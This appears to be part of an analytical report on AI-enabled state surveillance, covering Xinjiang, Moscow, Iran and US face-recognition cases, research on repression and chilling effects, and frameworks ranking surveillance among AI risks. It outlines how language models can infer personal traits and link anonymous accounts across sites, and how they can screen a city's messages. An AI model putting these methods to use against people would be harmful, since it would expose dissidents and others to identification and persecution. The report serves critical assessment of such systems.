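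The platform was also less complete than officials claimed. Human Rights Watch notes that an officer investigating a missing person could report that the person had left Xinjiang, which would have been unnecessary if the platform had been connected to police systems elsewhere in China. The missing identity cards in the table suggest a similar gap. If an officer had to report that a cardholder was in "political education", the platform apparently did not always have a record of who was in the camps.

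Finding code in an app does not prove that anyone used it. Human Rights Watch first reported that the app relied on face recognition from Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. It withdrew the claim a few weeks later, after confirming that the Face++ code did not work. The app had a function for comparing faces with identity photographs, but Megvii had not supplied it.

The detention policy mattered more than any other step. Official documents stated that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken", and the China Cables told officials to detain anyone they could not clear of suspicion. The same 24,412 names would have led to far fewer detentions if the police had needed evidence of a crime. Before judging the software, an assessor should therefore find out what officials must do after an alert and what they need to prove.

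### The platform since 2025

The detailed evidence about the platform is about nine years old. Many of the camps have since closed, while mass imprisonment and pervasive surveillance continue, according to a 2026 Financial Times article summarised in UHRP's *The Uyghur Reader*. UHRP is a Uyghur advocacy group, but the article drew on satellite imagery.

C4ADS's *Hardwired Repression* (2026) describes the platform in the present tense, as one of the systems that process data from checkpoints, Wi-Fi sniffers and biometric collection. C4ADS, an American research organisation that works mainly from public records, examined government documents from 2024 and 2025 and found references to American and Taiwanese technology in data centre projects across the region. The state-owned company China Telecom Xinjiang operates at least four data centres there. Sania and colleagues, whose sources mostly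 date from August 2025 or earlier, count the platform among the systems still expanding.

*Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a C4ADS study of Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, found that police bureaus are the main buyers of surveillance equipment and are acquiring AI-enabled biometric technology. The study drew on more than 300,000 procurement records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026).

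A contract shows that somebody bought a system, but the system may never have worked as advertised. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed some 76,000 procurement notices from across China and judged the coordination of the equipment "partial at best" and its effectiveness uncertain. Systems have probably improved since. But no newer copy of the app or bulletin has become public, so outsiders cannot say how many people the platform now flags in a week or what happens to them.

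### Reading every message

The Xinjiang app mostly handled facts that could be entered in a form, such as a meter reading or an account name. Language models let a government handle ordinary writing in the same way.

A keyword search finds only messages that contain a listed word. People who know that the police search for "protest" can write instead that they are going for a walk on Saturday and that everyone should bring blank paper. A language model given a description of what to look for can catch such messages because it can use earlier messages as context, but it will also flag some people who are not planning a protest.

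A model can read a city's messages cheaply, but checking its false alerts takes many staff. Suppose a city's million residents each send 50 messages a day, with 20 tokens in each (a token is a short piece of text, often a word). A small model that costs $0.10 per million tokens could read all billion tokens for $100 a day. If it wrongly flags one message in 10,000, it produces 5,000 false alerts a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take 417 hours, or 52 officers working eight-hour shifts.

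A government first has to obtain the messages, which is harder when end-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read them. Xinjiang's police responded by treating the use of WhatsApp as suspicious in itself and by plugging people's phones into machines at roadside checks. A man who gave his name as Nurmuhemmet told Human Rights Watch that officers returned his iPhone after five minutes without telling him what they had looked for.

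### Inferring traits and names from text

A language model can also infer things that a writer never states. Staab, Vero, Balunović and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Beyond Memorization* by asking models to guess personal attributes such as location, age, sex, income and occupation from comments by 520 Reddit users. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, got 85% right with its first guess and 95% when allowed three, at about 1/100 of the cost and 1/240 of the time that people needed. In one example, a writer complained of waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and the model guessed Melbourne because this way of turning at a junction is typical of the city.

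People set the correct answers by reading the users' comments, so the test covered only traits a patient human could have worked out. It therefore measured how much labour a model saves. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the figures are best read as a record of what was already possible in 2023.

A system that can infer a few traits about a person is close to being able to name them. In *Large-scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built a process that links accounts on different sites by what their owners write. A language model first extracts identity clues from each account, such as a profession, a home town or a hobby. The software turns these clues into a list of numbers, much as face recognition does with a face, and finds the most similar accounts on the other site. A model then compares the best candidates and either picks one or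 declines to answer.

The researchers tested it on accounts whose true owners they knew. One test matched users of Hacker News, a technology forum, with profiles on the careers site LinkedIn. Others matched Reddit users across film communities, or matched the earlier half of a user's posts with the later half. In the best case, the process found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it returned were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none at that level of precision.

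For 10,000 anonymous accounts, such a result would mean about 6,800 correct names and 760 wrong ones. An investigator who treats each name as a lead could tolerate that many errors. But if the police arrested everyone named, they would arrest several hundred people for something someone else wrote.

These tests probably overstate the danger to someone who is trying to hide. The Hacker News users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles themselves, and the researchers removed the link before the test. A dissident who never mentions a job, a town or a hobby gives the model much less information. But few people keep that up for years, and their old posts can still be analyzed when the software improves.

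### Attempts to use commercial chatbots

OpenAI's reports on accounts it has banned for misuse offer a rare view of how officials and their contractors use AI. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, summarises a case from February 2025 that OpenAI named "Peer Review". The operators, whose accounts OpenAI traced to China, used ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that would monitor social media for human rights demonstrations and pass the results to the Chinese authorities. They also used it to write sales pitches and analyse screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests.

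In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a user had asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The tool would have compared travel bookings with police records to warn of trips by people the police considered risky. The plan was to combine data in the way systems in Xinjiang do, but OpenAI had evidence only of a proposal, not a working system.

A February 2026 report described a user, linked by OpenAI to Chinese law enforcement, who had used ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", a campaign to harass and discredit critics of the government at home and abroad. The операtion appeared to involve hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, with ChatGPT assisting in the office work.

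All three cases depend on OpenAI's own account of conversations that outsiders cannot inspect, and they cover only users the company caught. They show that people working for or selling to the Chinese state wanted such tools, but they are a poor guide to how common the tools are, because a security service can run a freely available model on its own computers, where no company will see its requests.

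The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that receives much of its money from governments, reported in *The Party's AI* (2025) that Chinese authorities support language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, partly to monitor public opinion in these languages. These models matter because a police force with few Uyghur speakers could previously read only a small share of what Uyghurs wrote. The institute also found that Chinese police, courts and prisons use AI.

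### Failures to look for

**Wrong links between records.** A fusion system can attach one person's conduct to another person's file, and every later rule will treat that link as true. In Xinjiang, an officer phoned the mother of a woman called Aylin and asked the mother how long she had had her number. She said 11 years, and the officer told her that she was lying and that it was seven. Outsiders cannot tell whether the record was wrong, but the officer believed it over her. Frightened, she used her son's identity card to get a new SIM card. Two days later the authorities detained them both for buying it and using it to call Aylin.

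An operator should be able to show, using a hand-checked sample, how often its links are wrong. It should also be able to show that corrections reach every agency that received the original mistake. Rules about relatives and associates need special care, because one false link can put a whole family under suspicion.

Rules can use behavior as a stand-in for ethnicity or religion. Human Rights Watch found that most of the app's rules mentioned neither, but a rule about calls abroad mainly affects people with relatives abroad, and a rule about leaving one's home district affects people who need permission to leave it. Sometimes the systems target ethnicity openly. Sania and colleagues cite several "Uyghur detection" programs connected to cameras that feed the platform, and the research firm IPVM found an internal Huawei document on software that had passed a test of "Uyghur alerts".

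Removing the word "Uyghur" from a system therefore proves little. An assessor needs to compare how often the system flags members of each group and how many of those flags are justified. Amsterdam made a similar comparison with SlimmeCheck, a program for detecting welfare fraud. Its developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and the city shut it down after a series of audits.

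**Scores that nobody can contest.** A man called Alim spent several weeks in police detention in Xinjiang. He moved freely for a week after his release, until an alarm went off at the entrance to a shopping mall. At the police station, he protested that he had been released because he was innocent. The police told him that the list changed every day and that he should stay at home. He could not see his file, and Human Rights Watch found no formal procedure for requesting it.

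To contest a score, a person must know that it exists and what it is based on, and must reach someone with the authority to change it before the harm is done. That official must also be free to disagree with the software. In Xinjiang, officials who failed to carry out the campaign risked being detained, especially if they belonged to a minority. An officer therefore took a personal risk by clearing a suspect and almost none by sending an innocent person to a camp.

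## Finding out what surveillance does to people and to opposition

In Xinjiang, the government introduced surveillance and mass detention together, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from surveillance alone. Other governments use similar tools more narrowly, such as against demonstrators, women without headscarves or migrants. Individual cases show what can happen to someone the system picks out, but finding out whether surveillance weakens opposition as a whole requires data from many places over several years.

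### Moscow's metro cameras

Moscow had about 175,000 surveillance cameras by September 2020, all with live face recognition, and more than 220,000 by 2022, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). The judgment also describes one protester's case from his demonstration to his arrest.

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. The police anti-extremism unit found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel and collected footage from metro cameras. By 26 August it knew his name and address. On 30 August officers arrested him at a metro station and, by his account, told him that the cameras had recognised him. Russian law lets a person demonstrate alone without notifying the authorities, unless the demonstrator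 uses a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court decided that the cardboard figure was such an object because it had a prop, and fined Glukhin 20,000 roubles, about 283 euros.

The police reports mention only "operational-search activities", not face recognition. The European Court of Human Rights nevertheless found that the police had used the technology to identify, locate and arrest him, and that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. If police do not have to record how they found someone, counts of such cases will be too low.

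The software did only part of the work. After the arrest, the unit asked for recordings of the same 20 minutes from 22 cameras at one station, and officers watched over seven hours of footage to support a small fine. A government that uses this much police time on a case about a cardboard figure either has officers to spare or wants other people to hear about it.

Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases in 2023 and found that the cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. It also described preventive detentions, in which officers stop known activists in the metro before a demonstration. The police need only a watchlist for this, because the activist has not yet done anything for them to prove.

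Democracies also use facial recognition at protests. According to the *AI for Individual Rights newsletter* from HRF, a campaign group, police in Delhi checked faces at India's largest youth protest in decades against a police database in real time. Activists have asked the courts to decide whether this was constitutional.

### Dress rules in Iran and immigration checks in the United States

In April 2023 the Iranian police began using cameras to enforce the law that makes women cover their hair. The best evidence concerns cars. When someone reports an unveiled woman in a car, or a camera records her, the registered owner gets a warning by text message. The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reported in March 2025 that police and approved members of the public could file such reports through an app called Nazer. It also described face recognition at the gate of a Tehran university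 and the use of surveillance drones.

According to police figures published by Amnesty International, in the first two months of the campaign the police sent almost a million warnings and 133,174 messages ordering owners to take their cars off the road for a time. They confiscated 2,000 cars, about one for every 500 warnings, and referred more than 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts. Sending a message costs almost nothing, but confiscating a car requires someone to collect it. Many women in Tehran continued to appear in public without a headscarf.

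Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance*, offer a possible explanation for this, although they write about China. They argue that people who know they are watched start to police themselves and one another, but that the effect fades as they get used to the surveillance and reassess the risk. If Chen and Zhan are right, a study that measures obedience soon after the cameras go up will overstate the lasting effect.

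Officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use a face recognition app called Mobile Fortify on their phones. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025. An officer photographs a person, and the app searches government records that include about 200 million images. According to an internal document that 404 Media later obtained, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of US citizens.

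At the false match rate in the Hong Kong example, 1 in 100 million per comparison, searching 200 million images for someone who is not among them would return a wrong match 86% of the time. The app may use a much stricter setting, but its setting is not public. In an Oregon case that 404 Media reported in January 2026, officers scanned the same woman twice and got two different names, so at least one was wrong.

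Errors matter more when officers trust a match over other evidence. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' homeland security committee, said that ICE officials treat an apparent match as definitive and may ignore a birth certificate. A misidentified person then has no quick way to correct the mistake.

### Arrests that follow a wrong match

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. Face recognition software had wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a blurry picture of a man stealing watches. In February 2023 the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. The Washington Post counted at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States by January 2025, most of them of Black people. It found that police had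 often skipped basic steps such as checking an alibi.

In Woodruff's case, the victim had picked her photograph from a set the police showed him. His choice did not independently confirm the software's match, because the software searches a large database for the face most like the culprit's. An innocent person it returns will therefore usually look very like the culprit, and a witness is likely to choose that person. When Detroit settled with Williams in 2024, it agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone solely because of a face recognition result, or because of a photo line-up that directly followed one.

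British cases follow a similar pattern. In February 2024 a live camera near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, with a man on the Metropolitan Police's watchlist. Officers held him in the street and asked for his fingerprints, although he showed them identity documents. The Guardian reported in February 2026 that police had arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. Choudhury spent nearly ten hours in custody after police software matched him with another man of South Asian heritage.

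Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, because they became public through victims who sued or spoke to a journalist. Someone who accepts a caution or pleads guilty to go home will not appear in any count. The cases do show that a human check can fail even where the police have rules and the victim can go to court.

### How unrest leads to purchases

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether face recognition helps the Chinese government control unrest. They compared 344 prefectures, the administrative level between province and county. They took 9,267 cases of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of events in the news. Protests made up only about a quarter of the unrest in an average prefecture, and the rest was demands and threats, such as a threat of a boycott. They also picked out 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and face recognition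 companies from almost three million government contracts. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

They first tested whether unrest leads to purchases. They compared each prefecture with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as size, and accounted for nationwide changes. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much values typically vary), or about 18 incidents, purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations, or 0.7 contracts, in the next quarter. The average prefecture signed 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases hardly rose before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

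This is still a correlation. A new industrial district might bring both labour disputes and money for police technology, so the two could rise together without one causing the other. The researchers therefore used the weather to isolate changes in unrest that were unrelated to such developments. A thunderstorm can keep a crowd at home, but it gives a police department no reason to buy face recognition. If purchases rise after quarters in which the weather favoured unrest, unrest is the likely cause.

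Weather makes no difference on a day when nobody wants to protest, so the researchers combined 18 weather measurements with a record of whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. They then used a statistical procedure called LASSO to select the combinations that best predicted local unrest, such as thunder in one prefecture on a day of unrest in another. With this method, the effect of unrest on purchases was 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Weather alone, without unrest elsewhere, did not predict purchases, as one would expect if weather affected purchases only through unrest.

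The larger estimate deserves some caution because it comes from a single random split of the data. When Beraja and colleagues repeated the procedure with 100 splits, the median estimate was 0.24, close to the figure from the simple comparison. With either estimate, there is good evidence that Chinese police buy face recognition in response to unrest.

### Whether the purchases weaken later unrest

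Comparing unrest before and after a purchase would not show whether the technology works, because police buy it after trouble and trouble tends to die down anyway. Beraja and colleagues used the weather again. They asked whether weather that favours unrest produced less of it in prefectures that had already bought more face recognition. With everything in standard deviations, their basic result is

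effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × *A*,

where *A* is how far a prefecture's stock of police face recognition lies above the average. With an average stock the effect is 0.92, and with a stock one standard deviation higher it is 0.69, a reduction of a quarter. Prefectures that had also bought many high-resolution cameras saw a reduction of more than half. Cameras without the software had no detectable effect.

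When the weather was average, face recognition made almost no difference. A stock of the technology one standard deviation larger was associated with 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, or about one fewer incident every seven quarters. These figures suggest that face recognition limits surges in unrest but does little to reduce the usual level reported in the news.

The researchers acknowledge that the stock of technology, unlike the weather, is not random. A prefecture that buys a lot of face recognition may also have better officials or stricter police. In the researchers' tests, AI that hospitals, schools and other agencies had bought did not clearly weaken the effect of the weather, and neither did a history of unrest or ambitious local leaders. Allowing for police hiring left the result almost unchanged.

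These checks make other explanations less likely without excluding them. In two of the four versions, the main estimate narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level, and its margin of error overlaps with that of the estimate for AI outside the police. The count of unrest also depends on news reports. If police with better technology were also better at keeping incidents out of the news, unrest would seem to fall more than it did. The researchers reply that China has generally not censored news of local unrest, that their counts resemble those of Radio Free Asia, and that the result is similar for protests, demands and threats.

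The technology also changed police hiring. A year after buying it, departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new officers worked at desks.

### What the contracts do for the companies

Security contracts awarded after unrest also help the companies that win them. Beraja and colleagues followed companies before and after their first public security contract in a prefecture with above-average unrest. Within two years, the companies had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, such as shops. The companies were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting; only about 1% of companies with such contracts exported at all.

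One explanation is that police contracts give a company data as well as money, and the company can use what it learns from the data in other products. The researchers compared these companies with others that had won contracts from schools, banks or hospitals in places with as much unrest, and the police contracts still had a larger effect. They found no sign that rival companies did worse as a result.

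The researchers conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can strengthen each other in China, since unrest leads to government contracts, contracts lead to better software, and better software leads to more control. There is some evidence for each link, but the study did not trace the whole cycle, and the researchers do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. For someone assessing a single purchase, it matters more in practice that the purchase may improve a product the company then sells to other governments.

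### From buying support to arresting opponents

In *To Repress or to Co-opt*, Xu (2020) asks what a dictatorship does with the information it gains. He considers two ways a government can prevent an uprising. It can improve everyone's life a little, with welfare, schools or farm support, so that moderate critics stay at home. Or it can arrest the radicals who would organise a protest. Arresting a few people is cheaper, but only if the police know whom to arrest.

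Xu's theory is about a government's switch from welfare to arrests, which some invented figures can illustrate. A Chinese county has about 500,000 residents on average, so welfare worth 100 yuan a head would cost 50 million yuan a year. Suppose the county has 50 organisers, and that watching and detaining one person costs 100,000 yuan. If a fraction *p* of the people the police detain are organisers, catching all 50 means detaining 50/*p* people, at a cost of 5/*p* million yuan. Arrests are therefore cheaper than welfare once *p* exceeds 10%. Better surveillance raises *p*, so a government that only wants to save money will switch to arrests at some point.

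The theory also assumes that removing a few radicals can stop a large protest. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the classic illustration in 1978, using a crowd of 100 people. One person will riot alone, another will join if one person has started, another if two have, and so on. The first person starts and all 100 end up rioting. If the police detain the person who needs just one companion, the first rioter stays alone, even though the crowd is almost exactly as angry as before.

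Xu tested the theory using the Golden Shield Project, which China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. By 2005 its first phase had created population databases, internet monitoring, and identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a petitioner on a blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could send officers to stop the trip. A second phase added street cameras.

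Counties completed the system at different times, so Xu could use a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in spending and arrests in counties that had the system with changes in counties that did not have it yet. The comparison is fair if both groups would have followed the same trend without the system. The spending data cover about 2,860 counties between 1994 and 2007. The arrest data cover 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017, from a database of political prisoners that a US government commission maintains.

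After the system arrived, county governments spent more on police, courts and prosecutors and detained more activists. They spent less on welfare and provided fewer public goods. Central government paid for most of the Golden Shield, so the increase in county police spending is not just the price of the equipment.

The measurements have weaknesses. Police budgets also pay for ordinary crime fighting, and the prisoner database misses people whose cases never became known outside China. Xu identified early completion from a list of about 40 prefectures that the ministry had praised for excellent work. These prefectures may have had unusually capable police forces, whose spending would have risen anyway. Xu found the same pattern using several other methods that account for earlier repression or match similar counties. The pilot counties for the cameras did not have more political arrests than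 other counties beforehand.

The study measures what governments did, so it does not show whether the arrests prevented protest. It also covers much older technology than *AI-tocracy* does, mostly databases and ticket checks. Even so, it identifies a harm that does not appear in arrest figures. People the police never notice may still lose a school or a clinic because their government needs their goodwill less.

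### Measuring people who stay silent

A chilling effect is harder to measure than an arrest because it consists of things people did not do. The European Court of Human Rights found that using face recognition against peaceful protesters could have such an effect. The court was making a legal judgment about what the technology could do, so it did not need to measure the effect.

Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, came closer to measuring the effect in *Chilling Effects* (2016). In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. Penney counted monthly visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Visits had been rising, but they fell abruptly in June 2013, by roughly 20 to 30% depending on the measure, and then continued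 to decline. Articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same drop.

This design is strong because it records what people did rather than what they told an interviewer. Reading an encyclopaedia is lawful and harmless, so a drop in readership is a real loss. But the figures do not show who stopped reading or why, and interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news. The figures also capture a reaction to a sudden revelation. People who grow up under cameras never experience one, so researchers have no earlier period to compare against.

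Interviews can help explain why people change their behaviour under surveillance. For *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2024) interviewed people in Uganda and Zimbabwe, including activists and journalists. Interviewees described censoring themselves, avoiding meetings and phone calls, and no longer trusting colleagues who might be informers. Loss of trust may harm an opposition movement more than silence does, because people need to rely on one another to organise. This damage can occur even if the government has little working surveillance technology, as long as people believe it can watch them.

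Researchers cannot tell from a small group of interviewees how common these reactions are. They are also more likely to meet people who are still active than those who gave up long ago, so interviews may miss the strongest effects. In a country where the police beat opponents, it is also hard to tell how much of people's fear comes from the cameras and how much from the beatings.

Survey experiments avoid some of these problems by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions of surveillance. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) used two such experiments, with over 2,000 respondents in China, to study how reactions depend on how intrusive the surveillance is and whether people know that the state intends to control them. Random assignment shows that the descriptions caused the difference in answers, but frightened respondents may still answer dishonestly.

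### What frightened people hide from their rulers

That problem affects governments as well as researchers. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly supporting something one privately rejects. In *Now Out of Never* (1991) he used it to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. Citizens knew they were discontented but could not see how many others were too. Small events brought a few people into the streets, their presence encouraged others, and governments that had seemed secure fell within weeks, including East Germany's, despite its secret police, the Stasi.

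AI may make this problem worse for a ruler. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that autocracies lack the elections, free press and open criticism that show a democratic government when its policies are failing. An autocrat who relies on software instead will feed it data from frightened people and distorted reports, and may then trust its answers more because a machine produced them. Yang and Roberts (2023) similarly argue in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that a model learns from what people write, so one trained in a censored society will omit what people were forbidden or afraid to say.

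The protests in China in November 2022 show that dense surveillance does not reliably prevent protest. On 24 November a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people, and many Chinese people blamed Covid restrictions for trapping the victims. Crowds gathered in Urumqi, one of the most closely watched cities in the world, and then in Shanghai, Beijing and elsewhere. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, and some in Shanghai called on Xi Jinping to step down.

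The cameras and phone records were more useful to the police after the protests. Protesters told The New York Times that the police had called or visited them within days, in some cases after tracing their phones to the protest. Police also filled the streets where people had gathered. On 7 December the government dropped most of the restrictions.

Those who think surveillance strengthens autocrats have a good reply to Kuran. Software can now record what people do, so a government no longer has to ask what they think and risk a false answer. Location records show who visited a petition office, and payment records show who sent money to a prisoner's family. Xu relies on this when he argues that digital surveillance eases the ruler's information problem.

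He adds, however, that if repression becomes more common, people will hide more, and the ruler's information may get worse in the long run. He suggests that governments respond by keeping most of their repression out of sight. People can falsify behaviour too, by leaving their phones at home or attending a patriotic event they despise. Software that looks for dissidents needs examples to learn from, and if those examples are people the police have arrested before, it will mainly find more people of the kind the police already suspected.

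The two sides are partly talking about different information. To arrest an organiser, the police need to know who contacts whom, and passive data show this well. To predict whether a policy will bring people into the streets, a government needs to know how many would join if others went first. In Granovetter's example, this depends on what people would do in a situation that has not yet arisen, and many do not know themselves. Surveillance can therefore make a government much better at catching opponents while leaving it open to a surprise like that of 1989.

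### What a fall in protest can show

If protests fall in the months after a city installs cameras with face recognition, the cameras may have nothing to do with it. Chinese police tend to buy the technology after a peak in unrest, when unrest would be expected to fall anyway. In the data of Beraja and colleagues, the correlation between unrest in one quarter and the next is 0.30. A prefecture two standard deviations above the average, with about 39 incidents, would then be expected to have 13 or 14 in the following quarter even if it bought nothing. A police chief or a vendor could easily credit that fall of about two thirds to the cameras. The calculation treats all prefectures as alike, but it gives an idea of the size of the error.

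The assessor therefore needs to compare these places with others that had a similar peak in protest but did not buy the technology. The comparison should start on the day the system began working, since the contract may have been signed months earlier. If protest also fell in cities that bought cameras without the software, the software probably did not cause the decline.

Changes other than surveillance can also cause a fall in protest. In December 2022 the Chinese government was tracking down protesters while abandoning the zero-COVID policy they had protested against, so researchers cannot tell from the end of the protests alone which mattered more. Protest may also have moved to a town with fewer cameras, or continued after newspapers stopped reporting it.

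It helps to find out what the police did with the matches. If officers detained organisers or visited them at home before planned demonstrations, as in Moscow, that is a plausible way for the cameras to have emptied the square. If the police did nothing, fear may still have kept people away, but the effect could wear off once people notice that there are no consequences, as it may have with the text messages in Iran.

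Even good evidence that the cameras caused the fall would only show that protesting had become riskier or harder to organise in that city. The number of people who wanted to protest could still have grown.

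## Placing a use on the range from repression to existential harm

When cameras keep protesters out of a city square, the city's residents lose a political freedom. People who write about the risks of AI disagree about whether the next generation could regain it. Some class AI surveillance as a privacy problem, some as a threat to democracy, and a few put it in the same category as human extinction. They often have different cases in mind, because the term covers both an insurer guessing a customer's illness from her messages and a hypothetical world government reading everybody's mail.

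### From lost privacy to a lost future

Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, sorted 21 risks into six areas in *Taxonomy of Risks Posed by Language Models* (2022). Surveillance comes up in two of these areas. "Information hazards" include models that leak or correctly infer private facts, and "malicious uses" include illegitimate surveillance and censorship. If a model infers that someone is ill or gay, that person loses some privacy as soon as anyone else sees the answer, even if nobody acts on it. Weidinger and colleagues expected language models to make mass surveillance cheaper but did not claim to have seen it happen. OpenAI has since banned accounts that used ChatGPT for such work.

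Brundage and 25 co-authors were more concerned with what a government does with what it learns from surveillance. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists surveillance as a threat to "political security", along with propaganda and faked videos. In one hypothetical scenario, an office worker complains about the government online and orders materials for a protest. A policeman comes to his desk because a program has predicted that he will cause trouble. Brundage and his co-authors expected the worst effects in authoritarian states, but thought that democracies might also find it harder to sustain truthful public debate.

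Sania and colleagues give a more detailed test for this kind of harm, using six marks of authoritarian practice that they draw from political science. The examples in the table come from earlier sections, not from their definitions.

| Mark | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive capacity | The executive monopolises force and other means of compulsion | Officials in Xinjiang intern people whom the platform has flagged |
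| Accountability erosion | Oversight weakens or disappears | Russian police reports leave out how officers identified a protester |
| Symbolic safeguards | Checks exist but nobody enforces them | Police in the United States arrest a man after a face match without checking his alibi |
| Information control | The authorities monopolise or manipulate channels of information, including by invasive monitoring | Police in Xinjiang treat the use of WhatsApp as suspicious |
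| Anticipatory repression | Officials coerce or harass people in advance | Moscow police stop activists in the metro before a demonstration |
| Boundary control | The state shuts a group out of political life or human rights | Software raises "Uyghur alerts" |

These marks help identify the kind of damage a system does, but they do not measure how much. Sania and colleagues deliberately leave scale, purpose and impact out of their comparison of Amsterdam's abandoned welfare-fraud program with the Xinjiang platform. They also find that a system can be dangerous even if no single body controls it. When several agencies and companies share a system, each can blame the others and none is held accountable.

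*Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) groups city-wide face recognition with software that takes down social media posts and with "pre-crime" dashboards. All three take in masses of data and draw conclusions by methods that outsiders cannot inspect. This grouping is useful for designing safeguards, but it does not rank the systems by the harm they do.

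Authors who write about catastrophe rank harms by size. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of humanity but still allows an eventual recovery. One of its examples is AI surveillance that gives a government control over hundreds of millions of people. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, so only the government of a country as populous as China or India would reach that threshold alone. Grey and Segerie probably mean the threshold loosely.

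*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) treats the concentration of power as a malicious use of AI, like bioterrorism, and describes how surveillance could contribute to it. Totalitarian governments have needed millions of willing functionaries. With AI, a much smaller group could gather information on everyone and act on it. If that group also had persuasive software and autonomous weapons, the rest of society might be unable to remove it.

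The best-known version of this argument comes from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), lists surveillance with three other tools that he thinks favour autocracies. Swarms of armed drones could defeat armies and follow every citizen around. Propaganda could come from a personal AI system that uses years of data about someone to gradually shape all their opinions. An AI strategist, a "virtual Bismarck", could advise a ruler on how to use the other tools.

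Amodei assumes AI systems that amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he expects surveillance to go well beyond what the police in Xinjiang or Moscow have. A sufficiently powerful AI could break into almost any computer, read the world's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so.

Amodei's essay describes two steps from repression in one country to control of the whole world. Within a country, repression depends on human officials, who sometimes refuse to carry out inhumane orders. AI systems would remove that limit. Between countries, a state with far better AI could outwit and overpower its rivals. A state that took both steps could become a global totalitarian dictatorship. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democracies with advanced AI, then about undemocratic countries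 with large data centres, and then about AI companies. He calls domestic mass surveillance entirely illegitimate, and would treat some large-scale surveillance with powerful AI as a crime against humanity.

The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition. Amodei has a commercial interest in who may build AI, so his ranking of the dangerous actors deserves some suspicion, but his argument depends mainly on whether AI will become as capable as he assumes.

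*Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), an OpenAI researcher's personal opinion piece, describes a more modest scenario that doesn't require genius-level AI. If the American tax authority had an AI workforce, its leaders could order audits of their political enemies on a large scale. Each AI agent would carry out one lawful audit and might have no way of knowing why its superiors had chosen that person, whereas a human auditor might work it out from reading the news at home. The researcher considers such risks "no less catastrophic than bioweapons".

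The philosopher Toby Ord goes further in *The Precipice* (2020). He counts three kinds of existential catastrophe, namely extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and an unrecoverable dystopia. He then divides dystopias by who wants them:

- In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes its will on everyone else.
- In an undesired dystopia, people do not want the world they live in but cannot coordinate to change it.
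- In a desired dystopia, people want it because they are badly mistaken about what is good.

Surveillance is obviously useful in an enforced dystopia. It could also sustain an undesired one, if everyone reports their neighbours for fear that the neighbours will report them. It matters less in a desired dystopia, where few people would resist.

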